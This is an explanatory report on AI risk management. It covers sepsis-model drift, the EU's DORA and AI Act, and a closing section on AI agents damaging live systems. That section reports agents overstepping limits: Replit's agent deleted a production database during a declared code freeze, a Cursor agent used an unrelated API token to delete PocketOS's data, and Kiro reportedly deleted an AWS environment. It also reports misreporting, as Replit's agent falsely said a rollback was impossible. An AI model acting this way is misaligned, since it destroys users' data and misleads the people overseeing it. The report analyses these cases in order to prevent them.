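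*AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, studied drift. The researchers did not have Epic's model, so they trained substitutes on a public database of hospital records. The area under the curve of one substitute, a neural network that used the same kinds of input as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade.

The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022), the hospital switched in 2015 to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, which added codes and affected how it recorded risk factors for sepsis. It also acquired several other hospitals during the period. The new codes could have lowered the model's accuracy even if the patients had stayed the same.

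COVID-19 changed the patient population. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did.

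Part of this increase came from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the model had become worse. The remaining patients were sicker, so even a good model would have raised more alerts. The extra alerts could still be a burden, because hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

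### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Banks often summarise such changes with the population stability index, which compares how a score or an input is distributed at two times. An analyst divides the values into bands and finds the share of cases in each band before (*b*) and after (*a*). The index is the sum, over all bands, of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* ÷ *b*), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if every band's share is unchanged.

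A simple calculation from the COVID-19 figures uses two bands of patients. The share with an alert rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, and the share without one fell from 90.6% to 79.5%.

- With an alert: (0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205 ÷ 0.094) = 0.111 × 0.780 = 0.087
- Without an alert: (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795 ÷ 0.906) = −0.111 × −0.131 = 0.015

The index is about 0.10. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift that someone should investigate, and above 0.25 as a large shift. The index only just reaches the middle range, even though the proportion of patients with alerts had more than doubled and one hospital had switched the alerts off. Analysts usually use about ten bands, and splitting these two bands further could raise the index but never lower it. Still, a hospital that relied on the rule of thumb might have reacted later than Michigan's nurses did.

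A more serious limitation is that the index uses no information about outcomes. For example, a new virus might cause the same fever and fast pulse as sepsis, so that only 6 in 100 flagged patients have sepsis this year, compared with 12 in 100 last year. The relation between inputs and outcome would have changed, but the index would be zero if the share of patients with alerts stayed at 9.4%. The index can also rise when the model is working well, as when sicker patients arrive and the model correctly flags more of them.

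A hospital has to compare scores with later diagnoses to detect a changed relation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this for the newer version of Epic's model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They calculated the area under the curve for each week from March to August 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and found no drift. However, five and a half months is a short period compared with the decade covered by *AI Gone Astray*.

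Even this comparison becomes less reliable once clinicians see a model's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and some definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of infection. The model can look more accurate because doctors acted on its alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from clinicians.

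### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said their threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula.

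The point about thresholds is fair for false alarms, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer. But it would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases missed at 6, the threshold Michigan's own committee chose from within Epic's recommended range. The choice of threshold does not affect the area under the curve, which was 0.63. Tuning could not have changed the model's weights, which were fixed in the first version.

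Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. Epic recommends that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

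The new version is clearly better than the old one. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers also ran the old version in the background on the same patients, and its area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At one health system, the old version did about as well as Epic had originally reported. A single figure from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to how such a model will perform at another.

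False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught two and a half times the share of cases it had caught at Michigan in 2021. Comparing only the share of correct alerts would miss this improvement, because that share was 12% at Michigan, where sepsis was more than twice as common as the 2.9% in this group.

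The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the area under the curve was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with criteria based on the federal quality measure for hospitals, and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the Sepsis-3 figure fell to 0.75. That is still far above the old version's 0.47 at Michigan, though Kamran and colleagues used a different definition and a stricter cut-off.

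Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, are more critical. They tested the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area without training it on local data. Its area under the curve was 0.86 when they judged it by each patient's highest score. But staff receive alerts throughout a stay, so the researchers also checked at every hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. On this hourly test, the area under the curve fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

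Other researchers who evaluated individual predictions got higher figures, between 0.75 and 0.86 for predicting sepsis within four to twelve hours. Local training may explain part of the gap, but the methods also differ. Tuttle and colleagues averaged results from separate hours of the stay, so their figure excludes any accuracy gained by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

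The studies also conflict on whether to silence a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, a popular remedy for too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing in their 2026 study because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. A hospital would have to test the silencing rule along with the model.

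Better ranking does not guarantee that more patients survive. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. That study reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. It identified sepsis patients by billing codes and compared those treated before and after the alerts. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved nobody.

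### How far the hospitals were at fault

Epic was responsible for the original defect, which was in the model. But hospitals chose to use the model, and they commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists who can evaluate prediction models, just as they employ clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

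A local test is not especially difficult. Mass General Brigham ran the second version without showing its scores to anyone, then compared the stored scores with what happened to the patients. A small hospital could do something similar. With 66 sepsis cases and a true sensitivity of 33%, the hospital's estimate of the model's sensitivity would usually fall within about 11 percentage points of the true value, which is imprecise but enough to show that the model missed more than half of the cases.

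However, a hospital could have tested the model locally and still approved it. Dutta and colleagues mention a 2023 evaluation that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an area under the curve of 0.83 for the original version. A hospital that followed Epic's approach to defining sepsis might have obtained a similar figure and concluded that the model worked well. It needed someone who knew to ask what counted as sepsis and whether the alerts came before the doctors had acted. The editorial warned that local testing may become impossible for more complex models, and that developers would then have to publish more about their models or share code and data.

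The organisational failure is easier to establish after 2021, when the model's weaknesses were public. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version in two county emergency departments in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Hospitals with the sickest patients had the most reason to check the model, because researchers who studied nine hospitals had found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

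In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Some may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients, as it did at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study. Any that had not tested it by then could no longer blame Epic alone.

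## The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and AI Act

The Epic Sepsis Model ran as designed, but many of its scores were poor. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union's main technology law for finance, deals mostly with the opposite problem, where a system may be accurate but stops working. DORA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in most sectors and includes duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Both laws are relevant when a bank uses AI for a purpose that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan.

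### What DORA requires of a bank

DORA governs information and communication technology and has no separate rules for AI, so a bank has to treat a language model much like its other software.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act gives a financial company's directors "ultimate responsibility" for managing ICT risk. They must approve the resilience strategy, the recovery plans and the policy on suppliers, set the budget, and train regularly so that they understand the risks. The company also needs an independent control function for ICT risk and an internal audit function, which it can organise under the three lines of defence model.

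The company must also keep an inventory of its systems and their dependencies on one another, monitor for anomalies, make backups, and test its recovery plans at least once a year. Staff must record, test and approve every change to an ICT system, including a switch to a new version of a language model, although a bank would struggle to test a change that its supplier makes without notice. Very small companies have lighter duties.

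The company must record each incident and classify it by the clients affected, the duration, the geographical spread, the data lost, the importance of the service and the cost. It must report major incidents to its supervisor, which may offer advice, but the company remains fully responsible for handling them.

DORA requires independent testers, who may be employees, to test all systems that support critical or important functions every year. At least every three years, companies selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. DORA's examples of suitable tests range from source-code reviews to physical security checks. They do not include comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which is central to validating a credit-scoring model.

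DORA's rules on suppliers are especially relevant to AI because many banks rent their language models. A bank must keep a register of all its ICT service contracts and mark those that support critical or important functions. Before signing a contract, it must consider how easily it could replace the supplier. Contracts that support critical or important functions must include precise performance targets, inspection rights and a transition period if the bank leaves. The bank must also have a tested exit plan for these contracts.

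The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a supplier as critical if it matters to the whole financial sector. They consider how many financial companies depend on the supplier, how important those companies are and how hard it would be to switch. One of the authorities then oversees each critical supplier directly. A critical supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial companies may no longer use it. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank may depend on one of these businesses without a direct contract if its AI supplier runs models there.

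### A day without the AI supplier

Suppose a German bank uses an outside supplier's AI system to assess personal loan applications. The bank receives 2,000 applications a day, mostly from existing customers. At 08:00 on a Tuesday, a fault at the supplier's data centre takes the system offline for 24 hours. Its assessments are as accurate after the outage as before, so a validator would find nothing wrong with the model.

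Many of the bank's duties applied long before that Tuesday. It had to decide whether personal lending is a critical or important function, which it probably is if the bank earns much of its income that way. In that case, the bank had to inform its supervisor of the planned contract, analyse what an outage would do to its business, and prepare a fallback. The fallback is 40 loan officers who can each assess 15 applications a day by hand, so they get through 600 and the other 1,400 applicants have to wait.

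If the bank had tested this plan within the past year, it would have known about the shortfall. The board could then have accepted it or paid for more capacity, such as a simpler scoring model on the bank's own servers. A second AI supplier would help only if it did not depend on the same data centre. DORA therefore requires banks to consider whether their suppliers are closely connected and whether long chains of subcontractors make a service hard to monitor.

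On Tuesday morning, the bank has to activate its plan, record what it does, and work out whether the incident is major. Under a separate EU regulation, an outage of a critical service generally counts as major if it crosses at least two thresholds. These include two hours of downtime and an effect on more than 10% of the service's clients. The bank would probably cross both, since 70% of the day's applicants are waiting.

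The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The bank must also tell its board about the incident and inform customers if the incident affects their financial interests, for example if someone loses a deposit on a car because a loan did not arrive.

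If the fallback had handled all 2,000 applications, the downtime alone would not have made the incident major. The bank would still have had to record the incident, and to report it if overtime and lost business had cost more than €100,000, which is another threshold.

After a major incident that disrupts its core activities, a bank must review how quickly its staff responded, whether they alerted the right people and what caused the disruption. The supplier must help, either for free or at a price fixed in advance. The bank remains responsible for its own compliance with DORA even if the supplier was at fault.

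The same outage would probably not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act. That term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the system instead stayed online but gave women lower scores than men with the same finances, the discrimination could be a serious incident under the AI Act. It would probably not trigger DORA's reporting duties, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of the company's systems.

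### BaFin's guidance on AI

On 18 December 2025, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, published guidance on the ICT risks of AI. The guidance is mainly for insurers and banks subject to the EU's capital rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. BaFin based it partly on conversations with financial companies and states that it is not a binding interpretation of DORA. It covers DORA's articles on board responsibility and risk management but leaves out the simplified rules for some smaller firms.

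BaFin wants companies to include AI in the technology controls they already have. GRC Report's *BaFin Issues New Guidance on ICT Risks in the Use of AI* summarises the approach as managing ICT risk over a system's whole life, from sourcing data to retirement. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) explains that companies should also bring generative AI and large language models into their existing governance, testing and supplier management.

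US bank regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk. This is partly because a general rule about backups is easier to apply to a new technology than a detailed method for validating statistical models. A bank that follows BaFin's approach should know who is responsible for its language model and what to do if the model fails, but it would still need another standard for judging whether the model's credit assessments are good enough.

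### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act provides part of that standard. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices, or AI for listed uses. The listed uses include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, as National Law Review notes. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

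The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts its name to it, from the deployer, which uses it. In the outage example, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The table lists six central duties and the category each fits best.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Reach and maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Model-level |
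| 17 | Provider | Run a documented quality management system | Organisational |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign capable overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Organisational |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Runtime |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Runtime |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | Runtime |

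A bank that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to assess applicants' creditworthiness becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the system is accurate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, specifies what the chatbot's maker must then provide: technical documentation, information about known limitations and the ways the system fails, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. The bank would then find it much harder to show that its system is accurate.

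Banks that build their own AI systems can satisfy most of Article 17 of the AI Act by following the EU's existing rules on banks' internal governance. They must still meet the article's requirements on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The two laws may also involve different authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises the provider if the same company, or one in the same group, built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. This rule excludes systems that financial institutions provide. If the German bank's supplier had built both, the AI Office would supervise the supplier under the AI Act, while national authorities would supervise the bank's use of the system. The bank would report the outage to its financial supervisor under DORA.

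### Duties that do not fit one category

Article 15 is the closest of the six to what banks call model risk. Providers have to state their system's accuracy in the instructions and maintain an appropriate level throughout its life, though the act sets no figure. The article also requires robustness, which providers can achieve through backup and fail-safe plans. A provider whose credit system goes offline for a day without any backup may therefore have fallen short of Article 15, even if every score was accurate. The cybersecurity requirement concerns attackers who might, for example, tamper with training data. Since the 2026 amendments, a system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, automatically satisfies this requirement.

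Article 17 of the AI Act is organisational in form, since it requires written policies and clear responsibilities. But much of its content concerns the model, including procedures for testing and validating a system before, during and after development.

Article 26 of the AI Act combines organisational and runtime duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, suspend the system if it seems to present a risk, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the clothing retailer's refund agent were a high-risk system, sending its alerts to a disbanded team's mailbox would probably breach this article.

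Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires a person who monitors the system and can intervene (a human "on the loop"), rather than one who approves each action (a human "in the loop"). A stop button only helps if that person notices something is wrong, so it would not have prevented the retailer's double payment.

Article 14 has one exception, for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before a deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this check for police and border authorities.

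The logs that Article 12 requires help investigators reconstruct what a system did, but they do not restrict what it does. The article also requires less than the runtime record that Bhadane and colleagues propose for agents. Outside biometric identification, it does not require logs to show which rule was in force or on whose authority the system acted.

Article 72 is a runtime duty only in the sense that the provider monitors the system while people are using it. The provider gathers evidence over months or years to check whether the system still complies with the act, and this kind of monitoring is the usual remedy for drift. A duty like this would have suited the Epic case, since it requires the developer to collect evidence from its customers instead of leaving each hospital to discover the problem. One feature of the article does suit agents, since the provider must also analyse, where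 relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems.

Of the rules in the six articles, only the one on biometric matches requires anyone to check whether a particular action should go ahead at that moment. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union lists the risks that the high-risk rules address as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Most of these are properties of a model. The amendments mention agentic AI, but in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, under "other emerging AI technologies".

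DORA requires financial companies to limit access to systems and data to what approved tasks need, and to be able to cut network connections instantly. Both measures limit the damage an agent can do at runtime. But the access limits would not stop an insurer's agent from paying $4,800 on an outdated estimate, because the agent is supposed to have the access it uses.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

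Most of these duties are not yet in force. The rules for listed uses such as credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. DORA's timetable did not change.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14, 15, 17 and 26, for listed uses such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
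| The same articles, for AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Compliance by providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems | 2 August 2030 |

Article 72 is in a different chapter from the others, and the postponement does not mention it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. It therefore probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

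Older systems get a further exemption. If the supplier first sells its credit-assessment system in October 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to that system until its design changes significantly. The supplier can also sell more copies of the same type after the deadline. For a system built on a language model, the exemption may not last long, because suppliers replace these models often and regulators might treat a new model as a significant change.

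One organisational duty already applies to providers and deployers, who must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with these systems. The original version required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the weaker 2026 version, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

In December 2026, the German bank therefore has a legal duty to prepare for the failure of its credit-assessment system, but the AI Act's accuracy duty does not yet bind the system's supplier. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still limit what the bank can do with the scores.

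### Model risk as a legal part of operational risk

The EU's capital rules treat model risk as part of operational risk, while DORA and the AI Act do not address whether the two are separate. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) uses the Basel definition of operational risk and states explicitly that it includes "legal risk, model risk or information and communication technology (ICT) risk", which the Basel wording only implies.

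The regulation also defines each part. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based mainly on the output of internal models, caused by errors in the models' design, development, implementation, use or monitoring. ICT risk is the risk of loss from circumstances in the use of networks and information systems that might compromise their security, the company's processes or its services. DORA defines ICT risk in nearly the same words.

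Under these definitions, any loss from the day-long outage would fall under ICT risk and operational risk, but not model risk. If the system had stayed online and misjudged applicants, the loss could fall under model risk, unless the bank already counted it as an ordinary credit loss. It is also unclear whether a system rented from a supplier counts as an "internal" model. US bank regulators avoid this problem by explicitly applying their guidance to vendors' models.

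The EU's definition of model risk also includes failures that would count as organisational under the three-category scheme. It covers the use of a model for a purpose it was not designed for, as well as late or ineffective monitoring and validation. If a staff shortage put a bank's validators a year behind and they missed a decline in a model's accuracy, the resulting loss would legally count as model risk.

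An EU bank therefore cannot treat model risk and operational risk as alternatives. Its operational risk managers must record model failures, whoever validates the models. But the law does not require the bank to manage all operational risks in the same way, and doing so would be a mistake. The bank needs validation to check whether a credit model ranks applicants correctly and a recovery exercise to check whether 40 loan officers can cope without the model, because neither test can replace the other. Although model-level, organisational and runtime risk overlap in law, the categories remain useful for deciding who should do which test.

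The definition does not name runtime risk, but its list of included risks is not exhaustive, so a bank could add runtime risk to its own list of operational risks without a change in the law. WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that experts expect the labels in the EU's new loss-reporting system to help banks track risks that span several categories, including AI.

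The choice of label does not affect the capital that the standard rules require for operational risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRR* (2026) explains that the requirement now depends on a "business indicator", which measures a bank's volume of business from its financial statements. For a bank with an indicator of up to €1 billion, the requirement is 12% of the indicator. If the German bank's indicator is €800 million, it needs €96 million of capital for operational risk, regardless of how often its AI supplier fails.

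The formula gives banks little reason to argue over labels, but it does not directly reward them for preparing a better fallback. The €96 million could cover lost business, but it would not get the 1,400 waiting applicants an answer on Tuesday. The law firm Ashurst describes DORA as filling this gap. Before DORA, financial companies managed the main kinds of operational risk mostly by setting aside capital. Now they must also be able to detect, contain and recover from technology failures.

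## AI agents that damaged live systems in 2025 and 2026

Since July 2025, AI agents that were running normally have deleted data or taken down services in several real cases. In the invented case of the German bank, the AI system only stopped working. Most of the real cases involved coding agents, which write software and can also run commands on the computers that host it. Programmers separate the production environment, which customers use, from development and staging environments, where they build and test changes. Deleting a database is usually a nuisance in staging, but it can stop a business from operating if it happens in production.

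### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building with the agent. Lemkin heads SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

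Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had told the agent this many times, including eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. Both instructions were only text in a conversation. Nothing in Replit's system stopped the agent from changing the software or the data, and SaaStr concluded that Replit could not enforce a true freeze.

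The agent could reach the live data because a Replit app then used a single database for both development and customers. Lemkin had assumed there were two. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries returned nothing, and it responded by running destructive commands. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model produces such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of why it acted.

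The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back the deletion and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin nearly lost the data for good as a result. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback function that also reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the wrong answer but would not explain the fabricated reports and user data that SFist also mentions. The software company Tessl reports that Replit eventually restored the database.

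Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure "unacceptable", according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Within 72 hours he announced that each app would have separate development and production databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. Replit also introduced one-click restoration and gave the agent access to its documentation. It promised, and later released, a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the production database opens as read-only in the company's database tool.

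SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. This doubt seems fair, because the mode protects a project only while someone keeps it on.

### Amazon's Kiro and the dispute over the AWS outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer went down in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Cost Explorer lets customers track their AWS spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon publicly disputed this.

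The newspaper's account, relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

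The newspaper's sources linked a second incident to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon attributes the December outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says someone had set up a role (a bundle of permissions) wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It says the outage was brief and affected no other service, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production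 systems.

Amazon and the newspaper agree that the engineer's access was too broad, and Amazon has not publicly denied that Kiro used it to delete the environment. They disagree about the cause. Amazon blames permissions that staff had set up badly, which would make the failure organisational. On the newspaper's account it was also a runtime failure, because Kiro, while in operation, chose a drastic action that it should not have taken.

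Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage. But in comparing the agent with other tools, Amazon assumes that an engineer with the same permissions would have been about as likely to delete the whole environment. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. If agents choose drastic fixes more often than engineers do, giving both the same permissions is a mistake, because access that is safe for an engineer may be unsafe for an agent.

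It is also unclear whether someone had switched off Kiro's request for authorisation, as the senior employee's remark suggests, or whether someone approved the deletion. If someone approved it, having a human in the loop did not prevent the damage.

Amazon has an interest in its account because it sells Kiro, and the employees who contradicted it did so anonymously. The Decoder's argument that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with simple user error is weak, because peer review is an obvious remedy for user error too. On either account, a European bank would have to record any loss from such an outage as an operational loss, but how it categorised the failure could still affect what it fixed. It would check everyone's permissions if it saw only an organisational failure, but if it also saw a runtime failure, it would restrict what agents can do with permissions that are appropriate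 for its engineers.

AI can also contribute to an outage without taking any action. After problems with Amazon's retail site in March 2026, the company wrote in a blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that only one incident involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes a less direct link in some outages in November 2026. AI had uncovered security flaws, IT teams rushed to fix them, and some of the fixes caused systems to fail.

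### PocketOS and a nine-second deletion

The best-documented case of 2026 happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, and PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, published another after recovering the data.

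PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs that send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

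The agent used a single command to delete the volume that held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

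All of the deleted data was eventually recovered, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

Crane and Railway disagree about two details. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. Crane also complained, quoting Railway's documentation, that the company kept backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab said that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

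Both agree that the API carried out the deletion immediately. Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### An attacker's use of an AI tool at Binance

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance with the help of an internal AI tool they had no authority to use. The runtime failure was caused by an attacker rather than by an agent's own mistake. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report on Binance's findings, says the attackers prepared for months, compromising employees' computers partly through a fake job interview. They then used one of those computers and the AI tool to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets, and moved the money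 nine days later. Binance froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that it also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejected the accusation.

### Which safeguards would have worked

The table below gives a judgement on each event. "Organisation" means decisions people make in advance about access, backups and responsibilities. In a "check on the action", a person or software examines a particular step just before it takes effect.

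| Event | Better validation | Better organisation | A check on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Might have made the deletion less likely | Yes, by keeping live data in a separate database | Yes, if software had blocked changes during the freeze |
| AWS, December 2025 | Might have made the deletion less likely | Yes, with a narrower role | Probably, if a second engineer had reviewed the deletion |
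| PocketOS, April 2026 | Might have made the deletion less likely | Yes, by keeping the token out of the agent's reach | Yes, if Railway had asked a person to confirm |
| Binance, October 2026 | Probably not | Possibly, by detecting the compromised computers sooner | Possibly, by blocking the tool's actions or the transfers |

Restricting access is the simplest way to prevent deletions like these three, and it works whatever the agent tries to do. SaaStr believes that separate databases would have prevented its loss entirely. More recent cases suggest that many organisations still do not restrict their agents' access. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Someone had given the agent access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's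 *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

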